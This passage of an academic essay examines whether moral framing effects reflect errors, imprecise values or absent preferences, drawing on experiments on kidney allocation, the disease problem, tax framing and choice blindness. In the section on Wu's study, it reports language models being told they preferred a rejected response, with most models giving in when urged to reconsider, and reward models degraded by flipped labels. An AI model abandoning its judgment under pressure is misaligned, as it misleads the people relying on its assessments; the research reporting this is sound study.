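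Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, 22% of the possible inconsistencies appeared in the first answers and only 8% remained at the end. Students revised 46% of their inconsistent answers and only 2% of their consistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because somebody asked, although what they thought the researchers wanted may still have influenced them. The estimated variance of the random error in their choices also fell by 70%. However, one type of inconsistency persisted, about whether a choice should depend on outcomes that could have happened but no longer can.

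Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices between gambles to follow. One rule was that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. People accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and rules designed to be unappealing about 10% of the time. When their choices later broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in just over a third.

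Mistakes are therefore common, but they don't explain everything. Both studies are about money and risk, and people who revise an answer may be forming a preference rather than uncovering an existing one. Carelessness also seemed to explain little of the instability in the kidney studies, so if participants' unusual answers were errors, most were probably errors in how they weighed the patients.

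The accuracy of predictive models also favours a hidden value. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant, and the models were about 90% accurate on average, so most people's choices followed a pattern. The error reading explains this pattern with a few fixed numbers per person and some noise. But the models' accuracy shows only that people had stable leanings across most pairs of patients. The disputed verdicts come from the remaining cases, where a person could lack a definite value even if they have one almost everywhere else.

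### When no frame is undistorted

To correct an error, an analyst needs to know its direction. Suppose a person says "permissible" whenever *v* + *d* is above zero, where *v* is the hidden value and *d* is the shift caused by the wording. If there are two wordings, adding 1 to *v* and subtracting 1 from *d* for both leaves every predicted answer the same. So an analyst cannot tell from the answers which wording, if either, causes no shift.

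Approval in the whole group is 80% if the favourable wording is undistorted and 30% if the unfavourable one is. An analyst might take the midpoint, but that depends on the scale, coming to 55% in percentage points and 57% on the logistic scale. The 60% figure doesn't require choosing a neutral wording, but it assumes that the people who changed their answers resemble those who didn't.

We sometimes have good reason to trust one frame over another. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", a version saying "exactly 200" is better because it corrects a misunderstanding. If people who see both versions of a gamble consistently keep their answer to the simpler one, that is some reason to think the simpler version is undistorted. The error reading works well in these cases because we can identify both the mistake and the correct answer.

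Such a reason is often missing for the frames that matter most in moral judgment. Goldin and Reck say that where defaults or ordering affect choices, there is little reason to believe that any observed frame leads everyone to choose what they prefer. The disease problem has the same difficulty. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both accurate, and a version that gives both numbers still has to put one first. Judging a case on its own avoids order effects, but seeing another case first may reveal a consideration that the person would have missed. We could still insist that each of the 50 people has a value on one side of zero, but their answers wouldn't show which side, and the claim wouldn't improve predictions that already account for the wording.

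## Reading the remainder as imprecision in a person's values

The imprecision reading doesn't assume that each of the 50 people who changed their verdict has a definite value for the act. On this reading, their values favour one answer in most cases but don't settle this one, so neither of their verdicts misreports what they value.

### Neither better nor equal

Standard theories of choice assume completeness, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person with incomplete preferences has at least one pair of options where they prefer neither but don't consider the two equally good.

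Someone who prefers neither of two options might be indifferent or might have an incomplete preference, and the small-improvement test is meant to distinguish the two. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies it to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. If he prefers neither, the test is to improve one option slightly, for example by letting him contribute a little more to the fight, and see whether he then prefers it. If the original options were equal, the improved one would have to be better than staying at home, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. If he still has no preference, the original options were not equal.

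According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The philosopher Joseph Raz later applied it to the value of two careers, as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

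An error theorist can object that one option may be better by the student's own values even though he can't tell which, so a small improvement doesn't change what he reports. Wang replies that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. That reply addresses uncertainty about consequences, but the student could still be unsure how much each consequence matters to him. Someone who gave each an exact weight without knowing what it was would feel just as torn. So the test rules out equality more convincingly than it rules out a ranking the student can't detect.

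### Why an option might go unranked

Philosophers disagree about how to explain these pairs. Most write about which option is better, not which one a person values more, but their accounts apply to a person's values in much the same way.

Raz considers the legal and musical careers incomparable, meaning it is false that either is better than the other and false that they are equally good.

Ruth Chang thinks that this overlooks a fourth possibility, which she calls parity. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. But Chang denies that they are incomparable. She asks us to imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. If a small difference of one kind can't turn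 a comparable pair into an incomparable one, we can work back up the line and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. We should be careful with this argument because, as in the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time, many small steps can add up to a difference that no single step seems to make.

John Broome thinks these cases are just vagueness. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he holds the student's option of staying at home fixed and varies the option of leaving. Leaving is definitely better if the journey to Britain is easy and the student is likely to make a large contribution, while staying is definitely better if he will probably die on the way. In a range of cases between these extremes, neither option is definitely better, just as some colours are neither definitely redder than a reddish orange nor definitely not redder.

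Broome analyses vagueness with supervaluation. A vague term has many acceptable precise versions, or sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the middle range, leaving is better on some sharpenings and worse on others. On every sharpening, one of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equal) therefore holds, but it is indeterminate which. Raz would say that none of these relations holds.

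Broome once relied on what he calls the collapsing principle to rule out Raz's view. Suppose that staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is open whether leaving is better than staying. The principle implies that leaving is then definitely better. A range of truly incomparable cases would need borderline cases of this kind at its edges, so the principle would exclude it.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. Elson prefers to take holidays in large countries and has no other preferences about size. France is borderline large and Ireland definitely isn't, so Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China, which is definitely large, implies that France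 is definitely not large. Broome accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal truth, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without using the principle.

Broome also argues that the comparison should change gradually. As the journey to Britain gets safer, the case for leaving gets stronger, even within the middle range. Vagueness explains this easily, since leaving is better on more and more sharpenings. If leaving were simply not better anywhere in the range, it would be harder to say what is increasing. I doubt this argument is decisive, and Broome himself calls it inconclusive.

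On all three accounts, both of a person's verdicts can be compatible with their values. The vagueness account also suggests that a wording might affect a verdict by leading the person to adopt one acceptable sharpening for the moment.

### A set of weightings

Formally, the imprecision reading replaces a person's single value function with a set of functions. The person prefers A to B only if every function in the set gives A the higher value. If the functions disagree, the pair is unranked. A set with one function gives complete preferences, so the fixed value that the error reading assumes is a special case.

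Wang draws on a similar model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare the functions to jurors in a person's head. Each juror represents an ordering the person could permissibly have, and two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

Suppose act A saves lives but harms somebody, and act B harms nobody but saves no one. A scores *x* on lives saved and 0 on not harming, while B scores 0 on lives saved and 5 on not harming. If *w* is the weight on lives, A is worth *wx* and B is worth 5(1 − *w*), so A comes out ahead when

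*w* > 5 / (*x* + 5)

The person's values don't fix *w* exactly, but they do restrict it to between 0.4 and 0.6.

| A's score on lives (*x*) | Weights that favour A | Share of the person's range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none in the range | 0% | prefers B |
| 5 | above 0.50 | 50% | unranked |
| 5.5 | above 0.48 | 62% | unranked |
| 7 | above 0.42 | 92% | unranked |
| 8 | all in the range | 100% | prefers A |

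Raising *x* from 5 to 5.5 improves A under every weight, but A still doesn't beat B under every weight, so the pair passes the small-improvement test. The unranked zone runs from *x* = 3.33 to *x* = 7.5, above which A beats B under every weight. The third column also quantifies Broome's gradual change, since the share of weights favouring A rises steadily across the zone.

A frame could act by making some of these weights salient. Suppose a wording about lives leads the person to use a weight of 0.55, and a wording about harm leads them to use 0.45. At *x* = 5, they choose A under the first wording, by 2.75 to 2.25, and B under the second, by the same margin. At *x* = 8, they choose A under both. They also do so at *x* = 7, even though the pair is unranked, because B wins there only if the weight is below about 0.42. These two wordings reverse the choice only when *x* is between about 4.1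 and 6.1. Consistent answers under a couple of wordings therefore don't prove that a person's values rank the options.

If frames only select among the weights a person finds acceptable, they can change a verdict only when those weights disagree about which option is better. In the random utility model, by contrast, reversals become rarer as the gap between the options grows, but their probability never reaches zero. In the disease problem, someone might have no exact exchange rate between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. But if the chance of saving everyone rose to 99%, we would expect nearly any acceptable weighting to favour the gamble, and the wording should stop mattering.

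In the kidney studies, people who drew on more features gave less stable answers. The basic error model doesn't predict this result, but the imprecise-values model can account for it. If each feature adds a weight that the person's values don't fix exactly, people who use more features will leave more pairs unranked.

The model also changes what the retest floor means. If a person's values leave a pair unranked, their answer may vary even when the wording doesn't, because their mood or a recent conversation can favour one weight over another. Suppose the weight they use each time is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. At *x* = 5.5 they would choose A 62% of the time, and two answers to the same question would differ 47% of the time. Subtracting the retest floor then removes some of the effects of imprecision as well as noise. The 21 or 29 people in 100 left after the subtraction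 are those whose verdicts depend on the wording, not everyone whose values fail to settle the case.

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent an unranked pair, because when two scores are equal, any improvement to one response puts it ahead. Wang suggests giving an AI agent several reward models that weigh its objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option if all the models favour it, and treats the choice as hard if they conflict. The proposal is conceptual and Wang has not tested it. Somebody would still have to choose a set of weights wide enough that the agent doesn't treat hard choices as easy, but not so wide that almost everything is unranked.

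### Ranking only what every frame supports

An analyst usually sees a person's choices, not the set of weights behind them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that needs only the choices. Roughly, option *x* ranks above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the frame. They call frames "ancillary conditions", and their examples include labelling an option as the status quo and showing the person an arbitrary number.

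In the running example, we can treat each verdict as a choice between "permissible" and "impermissible". The rule ranks "permissible" higher for the 30 people who chose it under both wordings, ranks "impermissible" higher for the 20 who chose that under both, and gives no ranking for the 50 whose verdicts changed. Goldin and Reck treat the preferences of those 50 as unknown when they calculate their bounds. On the imprecision reading, there is no missing number to estimate, and the complete result is 30 in favour, 20 against and 50 unranked.

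Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule ranks *x* strictly above *y* exactly when all of a person's value functions do, provided that the person maximises some value function within each frame and every frame can accompany every set of options. In one of their examples, the weight a consumer puts on a good depends on a number the consumer has just seen. Checking the lowest and highest weights is enough to tell whether one bundle beats another. The same is true of A and B above, where only 0.4 and 0.6 matter.

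But an analyst can only include the frames that somebody has tested. If the tested wordings produce weights of 0.45 and 0.55, the rule ranks A above B once *x* passes 6.1, although the person's values don't support that ranking until *x* passes 7.5. Testing more frames can remove rankings but can't add any.

Occasional slips cause the opposite problem, because "never" is a demanding standard. With the 7.6% chance of a slip from the earlier example, a person with a completely firm view would have about a 55% chance of slipping at least once in ten answers, and a single slip is enough to erase the ranking. A practical version of the rule would have to allow for some noise, which requires judging how much of the variation is error.

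Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude choices made in frames that confuse or manipulate people. If the unfavourable wording in the running example were misleading, excluding it would leave 80 people who rank "permissible" higher. Analysts who apply the rule therefore still have to settle the dispute about which frames distort people's answers. The rule also isn't evidence for the imprecision reading, since Bernheim and Rangel designed it to take guidance from choices without assuming anything about the objectives behind them.

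### Measuring imprecision with money

Economists have tried to measure imprecision by letting people say they aren't sure. Their studies use gambles for money, so the results apply to moral verdicts only by analogy.

In *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, Butler and Loomes studied a well-known inconsistency. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over a bet with a low chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet. Butler and Loomes found that a model of imprecise preferences predicted both this reversal and an opposite one, which appears when people state an equivalent probability instead of a price. The moral reversals that Landy and colleagues found between matching and choosing have a similar structure.

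In the experiment, 89 students and staff at the University of Western Australia compared each bet with a series of alternatives, and said each time whether they "definitely" or "probably" preferred one or the other. The stretch of "probably" answers is the imprecision interval. In *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, Butler and Loomes report that when participants compared gambles in the same session, the average interval covered 21% to 28% of the range in which neither option was obviously better. Butler and Loomes argue that where this interval falls can explain several other departures from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

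Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, tested that claim on individuals. Their participants filled in a table for each gamble. One gamble gave a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17, and its table listed guaranteed amounts from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p. For each amount, participants marked whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. Somebody who was sure about the gamble up to £23 and sure about the money from £27 would be unsure over the interval from £23.50 to £26.50. Participants then had to mark a single switching point, even if they were unsure, and this counted as their valuation.

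On average, 87% of the 79 people in the analysis reported an interval for a given gamble, ranging from 61% to 100% across gambles. When people saw 14 of the gambles again later in the session, the average width of their intervals hardly changed.

Across the 14 repeated gambles, average interval width explained 82% of the differences in how much people's valuations varied. The relationship was much weaker for individual answers. Each extra £1 of interval width was associated with a gap about 11p larger between a person's two valuations, and the whole statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation.

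Imprecision explained systematic inconsistencies much less well. For example, 79% of people valued £22.50 for certain above an 80% chance of £30, but only 31% valued a 25% chance of £22.50 above a 20% chance of £30. Under expected utility theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change anyone's ranking. Cubitt and colleagues ran 24 tests of whether people with wider intervals were more likely to switch in this problem or a related one. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. They conclude that imprecision was not the main cause of these anomalies.

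For framing effects, this suggests that imprecision may explain variation in answers more easily than it explains why a wording moves most people in the same direction. A set of acceptable weights allows the wording to affect the answer, but something else has to explain which weights the wording makes salient. In the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman's account of gains and losses could explain that.

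It is also unclear what a "not sure" answer measures. Participants had a financial reason to state their valuations accurately but no reason to report imprecision accurately. Butler and Loomes doubt that anyone could devise a simple incentive to do so. Someone with an exact preference might guess the purpose of the experiment and mark a few rows on either side of that preference as "not sure". But the number of rows people marked seems to have depended on the question. In Cubitt and colleagues' study, the "not sure" intervals shrank from about 25% of the possible range to about 15% as gambles came closer to a certain outcome.

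Even an honest report of being unsure fits more than one reading. Cubitt and colleagues suggest that people may say they aren't sure because they know their choices vary, which is compatible with noise around an exact value. Or they may lack decisive reasons for either option, which is closer to the imprecision reading. The middle column could also include people who are indifferent. Wang doubts that a survey could solve this by adding a separate "incommensurable" answer, because most respondents couldn't reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty.

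### Trading in circles

A traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit them. Suppose someone starts with A at *x* = 5.5. A trader offers B in exchange and describes the choice in terms of harm, which makes a weight of 0.45 salient. B is worth 2.75 and A about 2.48, so the person accepts. The trader then talks about lives, which makes a weight of 0.55 salient, and offers a version of A with *x* = 5. This is worth 2.75 and B only 2.25, so the person accepts again. They now have a version of A that is worse than the original at every weight in their range. The trader could keep going and charge a small fee for each swap.

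The person's values did not require these trades, though. If each new option scored higher than the last under every function in the set, the final option would also score higher than the first, so strict preferences cannot form a cycle. The person loses by trading between unranked options and forgetting what they gave up. If they refused any option that was worse under every weight than one they had previously held, they would accept B and then keep it.

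Bernheim and Rangel prove a related result for a planner who acts on a person's behalf. The planner treats *x* as at least as good as *y* if the person never chooses *y* without also being willing to choose *x*. A series of such comparisons can't form a cycle if any of them is strict. This rules out such cycles for the planner, but not for a person who follows whatever weight the latest wording suggests.

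Remembering past options has a drawback, because the person will sometimes refuse an offer they would have accepted if it had come first. This would look like an order effect to an analyst who sees only the last choice. Some order effects could therefore come from people avoiding a loss rather than from confusion about the case.

The objection also doesn't help us choose between the readings. A person with an exact weight of 0.5 would accept the same trades if the wording distorted that weight by 0.05 in either direction. And even if incomplete preferences were irrational, people could still have them.

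### Whether the edges move

A more serious problem for the imprecision reading is that the frame may change the edges of the unranked zone. Butler and Loomes started half of their participants with alternatives that were clearly better than the gamble and half with alternatives that were clearly worse. For the bet with a high chance of winning, the upper edge of the interval was between 60% and 80% of the way along the range, depending on where participants started. They also found different patterns of imprecision when they measured it in money than in probabilities.

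The response table could have influenced Cubitt and colleagues' results. In one series of gambles, the gap between the best and worst prizes grew from £4 to £24, and the average interval stayed at 25% to 27% of that gap. The table always covered exactly that gap, so people may partly have been marking off a similar portion of each table. That can't be the whole explanation, because intervals narrowed near certainty even when the table stayed the same length.

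Suppose a wording shifts a person's acceptable weights from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.65. At *x* = 7, A and B are unranked under the original range, but A ranks higher under every weight in the new one. The wording would then affect whether the person's values rank the two options, as well as which one they choose when the options are unranked.

One reply is to combine the ranges from all frames and count A as better only if it ranks higher at every weight in the combined range. Here that range runs from 0.4 to 0.65, which leaves the pair unranked at *x* = 7. Bernheim and Rangel's rule works in much the same way. But if every reversal enlarges the unranked zone, then by definition frames never change verdicts outside it, and no result could count against the imprecision reading.

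To keep the claim testable, researchers would have to measure the zone before they look for reversals. They could vary the number of lives at stake under one wording, record the range in which each person is unsure, and then try a different wording at numbers well outside that range. Small shifts near the edges would not be a serious problem for the claim, since a person's values may be vague about where the zone ends. But frequent reversals far outside the zone, clearly above the retest floor, would mean that framing affects more than choices between options the person's values leave unranked.

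## Reading the remainder as a sign that there was no preference to find

On both the error reading and the imprecision reading, people already have relevant values when they are asked about a case. Kahneman took a more radical view of the disease problem, writing in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame" (quoted in *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, Matt Zwolinski's review of the book for Bleeding Heart Libertarians). He made the same claim about the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, and about a tax question devised by the economist Thomas Schelling.

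### Schelling's tax question

Schelling asked his students whether a tax reduction for having children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. Almost all of them said no. He then pointed out that the tax code could have treated families with children as the standard case and charged childless couples extra, and asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich. The students said no again.

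No tax system can satisfy both answers. McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested the question with tax bills like these:

| Tax owed by a couple | Income of $25,000 | Income of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With two children | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Without children | $4,000 | $33,000 |
| Gap | $1,000 | $3,000 |

We can call the gap a reduction for parents or a surcharge on the childless. The students' first answer, about the reduction, requires the gap to be no larger for the rich than for the poor, but their second answer, about the surcharge, requires it to be larger for the rich.

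Kahneman argues that people follow a simple rule of favouring the poor when in doubt. The rule can't settle this question because there are poor couples on both sides of the gap. If poor couples as a group must pay a fixed total, widening the gap at $25,000 helps poor parents at the expense of poor couples without children. The wording leads people to think about one of these groups and overlook the other. Someone could therefore be firmly committed to helping the poor and still have no view about how large the gap should be.

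McCaffery and Baron asked 49 people to rate the same tax bills under both descriptions. For couples with one earner, 19 people judged the reductions too generous to the rich and the surcharges too harsh on the poor, while only one showed the opposite pattern. For couples with two earners, the split was 13 to one. The effect is systematic, but 29 people in the first case and 35 in the second showed neither pattern. McCaffery and Baron also mention a survey of 219 employees of German firms in which Traub tested and rejected Schelling's hypothesis.

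Kahneman concluded that our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not substance. Three examples are not enough to support that, especially when many people don't reverse their answers even in the tax example. According to *Framing Effects*, we don't have enough evidence to say whether his claim about missing preferences is true of ethical judgments.

### Answers without opinions and answers built on the spot

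There are two main accounts of how people could answer a question without having a preference beforehand.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides between interviews. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. In a 1964 essay, Converse argued that the answers to it fitted a population where some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. He later called these coin-toss answers non-attitudes. People may give them because an interviewer expects an answer and they don't want to seem ignorant.

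If everyone either has a firm view or answers at random, anyone who changes sides between the first two interviews must be answering at random, so half of these people should change again by the third. In the earlier example, where 28 people in 100 answered at random and the rest never slipped, the odds of reversing the next time would be about 11 times as high for people who had already reversed once as for those who hadn't. For moral dilemmas, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found odds about five times as high. Their estimate also adjusts for some people and dilemmas being more changeable than others, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people don't divide neatly into those with firm views and those who answer at random.

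Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse's respondents might have had real opinions that vague questions measured badly, which is the error reading applied to politics.

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff developed a different account, in which people construct many of their preferences while answering. In a 1991 article, Fischhoff contrasted two views. In the first, people already have an answer to any question about their values. In the second, they have only some basic values and must work out what these imply when a question is unfamiliar, so the wording can affect which values they think of. McCaffery and Baron explain their tax results by saying that people want to help children, avoid penalties and make the rich pay more, and apply whichever of these norms the description makes most salient.

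The two accounts lead us to expect different patterns of answers:

| Situation | Non-attitude | Constructed preference |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | The answer often changes | The answer usually stays the same |
| A new wording | Changes are mostly unpredictable | Many people move in the same direction |
| An option to give no opinion | Many people take it | Fewer people take it, since they have reached a view |
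| Later questions | The answer has little influence | The person may build on the answer |

Non-attitudes therefore contribute mostly to the retest floor, and subtracting the floor removes much of their effect. So the 21 or 29 people in 100 whose verdicts still depended on the wording are more likely to have constructed their answers than to have answered at random.

But constructing an answer doesn't show that someone lacked a preference. Most people have never considered whether they would rather save 7 strangers or 9,000, yet nearly all would reach the same answer under any wording. It would be strange to deny that they preferred it all along. The no-preference reading is plausible only when the answer people construct depends on how they are asked.

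### Defending a choice one did not make

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with a different one. In a 2012 study, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. Some rated general principles, and others rated positions on current controversies. The researchers had rigged the paper so that turning a page reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. They then asked participants to explain their answers, and 69% failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments against the position they had just taken.

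Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of judgments that developers use in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, labelled it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had chosen a response explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The response swapped in wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

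It is tempting to conclude that these people had no preference. Their written justifications suggest otherwise in many cases:

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| Details that matched the response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details that matched the swapped response | 21% |
| Only general praise | 35.5% |

When people accepted the swap but gave a reason specific enough to trace, the reason matched their original choice 62% of the time, so they had retained something about that choice. AI models did most of the sorting, though, and Wu acknowledges that having humans check part of it would strengthen the result.

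Using choice blindness as evidence for the no-preference reading also has a simpler problem, which is that the participants had already made their choice when the swap happened. Somebody could have a good reason for choosing a response, forget a minute later which one it was, and trust what the page showed. Finding out whether the original choice was arbitrary would require asking for it again without a swap, which Wu lists as future work. The stronger evidence for construction comes from the later effects of false feedback. Wu cites studies in which false feedback about which face people had found more attractive influenced their later choices, and in which reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

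Wu's second experiment tested whether AI judges would be more reliable. Fifteen language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the response it rejected. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

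Wu concludes that the models caught the false statements by matching text instead of monitoring themselves. The evidence is mixed. Removing the models' explanations from the conversation made DeepSeek-R1 accept 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%, but the increase was significant in only four of the fifteen models. In any case, a model doesn't need a preference to catch a false statement by rereading the conversation.

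In the third experiment, Wu trained two small reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses after reversing some of the labels, then measured the average gap between the scores each model gave to preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 16% of the labels halved this gap in the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. With half of the labels reversed, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than picking one at random, although the highest score kept rising as the number of responses grew.

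Randomly reversing labels imitates non-attitudes reasonably well. If about a third of the labels were coin tosses, 16% would be wrong, because a coin toss produces the right label half the time. Constructed preferences would do different damage, because a shared wording pushes many labels in the same direction. Wu also found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the models' ability to tell good responses from bad ones, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

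### Changing one's mind while explaining it

Interviews can show people still forming a view. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public which features of patients should matter when a hospital allocates a kidney. Participants then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasons. Two of the pairs came from the earlier kidney research, where many people had changed their answers.

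Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. Two of them did so when the interviewers asked why a patient's dependents mattered. Another had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count, but began to use them during a comparison as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some thought that more information about the patients might change their decision.

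Keswani and colleagues describe these changes as both learning and preference construction, but the two differ. The participant who reconsidered working hours seems to have already cared about quality of life and then noticed its connection to working hours, which is learning what one's values imply. If the participant would have ignored working hours after a slightly different conversation, the change looks more like construction. We can't tell which it was from one interview per person. The other 16 participants did not change their view of what mattered, even though the interviewers kept asking them for reasons.

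### The rational agent inside

When a person's choices are inconsistent, economists often try to work out what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In a 2016 paper, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

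Their main example is a cafeteria customer who picks cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. Suppose this customer could reason without limits and knew all about the cake, the fruit, their own health and the effect of the display. The food they want could still depend on the display, because seeing the cake first may make them want it more, and that is not a mistake in reasoning. An economist who says that the customer must really prefer one of the two is assuming that a stable preference exists.

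Something similar may happen in the disease problem. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) quotes Kahneman and Tversky's description of people who had given conflicting answers. After rereading both versions, they still wanted to avoid the risk when the problem was about saving lives and take it when the problem was about deaths, but they also wanted to be consistent. If they had a hidden preference, noticing the conflict did not reveal it. Kahneman and Tversky never reported how many people reacted like this, though. In a more recent experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, people who changed their answer with the wording tended to think this was reasonable.

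Infante and colleagues' argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found a true preference, but it doesn't show that nobody has one. If a reader has misunderstood the wording, correcting the misunderstanding may well reveal what they prefer. Moral verdicts are also supposed to depend on the act, whereas it is fine to want cake because it is in front of you. Someone who learns that their verdict depended on the word "die" has a reason to make up their mind, but that doesn't mean they already had a preference.

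### Discovering a preference through practice

The economist Charles Plott accepted that people's first choices in an unfamiliar task are often erratic. His discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, is that people still have consistent preferences, which they discover through practice, feedback and incentives to choose well. If he is right, one-off surveys make preferences look less stable than they are.

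Some people in the kidney studies fit this description. The largest group of those with stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. But a person who invented a rule in the first session and stuck to it would behave the same way. The 153 people whose answers and rules both stayed unstable had just as much opportunity to practise.

A bigger difficulty is that participants in these studies got no feedback. A shopper who buys the wrong coffee finds out by drinking it, but the participants never learned whether they had given the kidney to the wrong patient, and it isn't clear what finding out would involve. Plott's hypothesis therefore suits markets better than moral dilemmas, although a doctor who lives with the results of real decisions may get something closer to the feedback it requires.

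A more direct reply to Kahneman is that many moral verdicts are stable without practice, as the retests of the dilemmas and the easier kidney choices showed.

### Steady reasons behind unsteady verdicts

People might also be sure about what counts for and against an act while being unsure what to do overall. Andow (2017), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, gave 98 people one version or the other of the disease problem. He then asked whether particular outcomes counted in favour of each programme or against it. The share choosing the certain programme was 66% when the wording was about saving people and 20% when it was about deaths. Judgments of relevance moved much less:

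| Judgment | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 survivors count in favour of the certain programme | 87% | 90% |
| The 400 deaths count against the certain programme | 74% | 92% |
| The chance of saving everyone counts in favour of the gamble | 94% | 84% |
| The chance of losing everyone counts against the gamble | 91% | 84% |

Only the difference in the second row was statistically significant, and a large majority agreed with every statement under both wordings. This is evidence against the idea that moral intuitions are only about descriptions. But agreeing that 400 deaths count against a programme doesn't show how much they count. A small change in the weights could reverse a choice without changing any of these judgments, so the results fit the view that people construct preferences from stable basic values as well as they fit the imprecision reading.

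Order can also affect judgments of relevance. In one of Andow's trolley experiments, 93% of people agreed that saving five lives was at least one moral reason to divert the trolley when they saw that case first, but only 75% agreed when they had just considered pushing a man off a bridge. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that participants were instead judging whether the act was right overall. He repeated another of Andow's experiments with 399 people. With the original wording, agreement fell from 91% to 62% when the bridge case came first, but with a clarified version it was 95% in one order and 93% in the other.

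Dabbagh may be right that people misunderstood the original question. But in his clarified version he also told them that saving five people "is a positive aspect" of the act before asking whether they agreed that it counted in favour, which comes close to giving them the answer. Andow had already explained in the first of these experiments that there can be reasons on both sides, and the order effect still appeared.

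### Frames that bring out real reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon might prefer following the goddess Artemis's will to abandoning his fleet, and prefer abandoning his fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out a reason that bears on the decision, and that a rational person should be able to look at a hard choice from more than one perspective.

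An obvious objection is that Agamemnon can keep both descriptions in mind and weigh all the reasons together. Changing the description shouldn't then change his preference. Bermúdez can reply that Agamemnon may have no way of weighing a father's duty against a commander's. But then his values don't rank the two options, which is the imprecision reading. McKenzie and colleagues treat Bermúdez's cases in much the same way, as conflicts between values that a person has not resolved. They also note that he doesn't use his account to explain simple effects such as the disease problem, where it is harder to see what separate reasons "200 saved" and "400 die" would bring out.

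Whether or not Agamemnon is rational, he has too many values that matter, and nobody would say he has no opinion about killing his daughter.

### How local the claim has to be

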